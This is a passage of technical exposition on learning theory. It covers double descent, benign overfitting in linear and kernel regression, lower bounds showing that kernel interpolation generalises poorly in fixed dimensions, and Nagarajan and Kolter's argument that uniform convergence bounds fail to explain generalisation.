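| 500 | 1.0σ² |
| 990 | 110σ² |
| 1,010 | 111σ² |
| 2,000 | 1.0σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.010σ² |

The rise towards k = n and the fall beyond it are known as double descent. Predictions can still be poor when the contribution from noise is small. With coordinates of equal variance and k = 100,000, for example, the smallest-norm solution loses about 99% of the target.

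The smallest-norm fit can still recover the target if the target depends on a few strong coordinates and D weak ones are available to fit the noise. When D is much larger than n, the weak parts of the training inputs are almost orthogonal to one another. The fit then behaves like ridge regression on the strong coordinates and uses the weak ones to absorb the residuals. The absorbed noise adds only about nσ²/D to the squared error at a new input. This is called benign overfitting. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) credits Bartlett, Long and others with early results on when it occurs in linear regression.

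We can now see where the standard proof breaks down. Take σ² = 0.25, n = 1,000 and D = 100,000, so that the excess risk is about 0.0025, and suppose that f* is in H. The three brackets of the sample error are

{0.2525 − 0} + {0 − 0.25} + {0.25 − 0.25}.

The split is still correct and the middle bracket is still at most zero, but the proof drops this bracket. Here the bracket equals −0.25, and dropping it leaves a bound of at least 0.2525. Any function that fits noisy data exactly has zero empirical risk, so its risk exceeds its empirical risk by at least σ². A bound on this gap, however sharp, therefore cannot show that the excess risk is small.

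### Common kernels in a fixed dimension

Benign overfitting requires many weak directions, and common kernels in a fixed dimension do not have enough of them. With the kernel min(x, x′), the smallest-norm function that interpolates the data joins neighbouring points with straight lines. At a fraction u of the way between two points, noise gives this function a variance of σ²[(1 − u)² + u²], which averages to 2σ²/3 over the interval. More data moves the points closer together but does not reduce this average. For σ² = 0.25, the excess risk stays near 0.17, whereas ridge regression in the earlier example reached 0.005 with 10,000 examples.

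Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, prove a similar result for a large family of kernels, including Sobolev kernels. For every ε > 0 and all sufficiently large n, the excess risk, averaged over the noise, is at least a constant times σ²n^(−ε) with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs. The proof uses the effective dimension N(λ). Noise contributes about σ²N(λ)/n to the excess risk, and lowering λ can only increase this contribution. When λ reaches n^(−1/p), N(λ) is of order n, so the contribution is of order σ². The approximation σ²N(λ)/n can be proved only for slightly larger λ, which is why the bound has the factor n^(−ε).

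The family also includes the neural tangent kernel on a sphere, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. Such a network predicts poorly if it fits noisy data exactly. Li and colleagues conclude that something other than this kernel must explain benign overfitting in practice.

Karhadkar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that is a true constant, for Sobolev spaces of order between d/2 and 3d/4 and for related spaces with other norms. The result covers every exact fit whose norm is within a fixed factor of the smallest possible. They first build an exact fit from separate bumps around the data points, which gives an upper bound on the smallest norm. They then show that a fixed fraction of the points are both noisy and well separated. Near each of these points, a function whose norm is bounded in this way cannot return to f* quickly, so it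 is wrong on a region with a volume of order 1/n. Since the number of regions is proportional to n, their total volume does not shrink as n grows.

Adjusting the kernel's width does not help, according to *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022), although exact fits can work if the dimension grows with n. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reports another exception, in which adding a narrow spike to the kernel can restore the optimal rate. A spike of height nλ adds nλ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, as in ridge regression. The fitted function therefore matches the ridge fit almost everywhere, but has a thin spike at each training point that reaches the noisy label.

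### The critique of uniform convergence

Uniform convergence can also fail when the labels contain no noise. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, a few input coordinates determine the label, and D others contain only noise, with total variance 32. The algorithm starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step for each example. When an input's score is then multiplied by its correct label, 1 or −1, the useful coordinates contribute about 4 to the result and the noise coordinates contribute the rest.

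At a new input, the noise contribution has mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D). For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier errs on roughly one input in 25,000. At a training input, the noise contributes about +32 because the weights contain that input's own noise. A standard Rademacher bound with weight norm 6√n, input norm 5.7 and margin 36 gives 1.9 for every n.

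Nagarajan and Kolter then rule out any refinement that only shrinks the class. They keep only the classifiers that the algorithm produces on a set of typical samples with total probability 1 − δ. Reversing the sign of all the noise coordinates in a sample, while keeping the labels, gives a mirror image that is just as likely as the original. For small δ, the typical set therefore contains some sample together with its mirror image. The classifier trained on that sample scores about 4 − 32 = −28 on the mirror image and gets every label wrong. Its risk is nearly 0 but its empirical risk on the mirror image is 1, so a bound on the largest absolute gap between the two risks over these classifiers must be close to 1.

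They found the same effect in a two-layer network with 100,000 units that separated two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell like n^(−0.5) as the number of training examples, n, grew from 4,096 to 65,536. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label, the network misclassified every point.

This is consistent with the theorems showing that uniform convergence is necessary for learning. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that those theorems concern whether a class is learnable at all, whereas a particular algorithm can do well on a particular distribution without uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that uniform convergence might still explain generalisation when explicit regularisation is used.

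Nagarajan and Kolter's argument applies only to two-sided bounds. The empirical risk on the mirrored sample is too high, but this is harmless because the proof for empirical risk minimisation needs only an upper bound on R(fₙ) − Rₙ(fₙ). Every classifier left in the reduced class has a small risk, so the one-sided bound holds. But proving it this way requires already knowing that the classifiers predict well, and they argue that existing tools in effect bound the two-sided gap.

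A different proof works in the linear example. We delete the noise weights and use uniform convergence to get a good bound for the few weights that remain. The noise weights can change the prediction at a new input only if their contribution exceeds 4 in absolute value, and we can calculate that probability directly because the new input is independent of the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that the weights of trained deep networks split similarly, into a simple part that determines most predictions and a part specific to the training sample.
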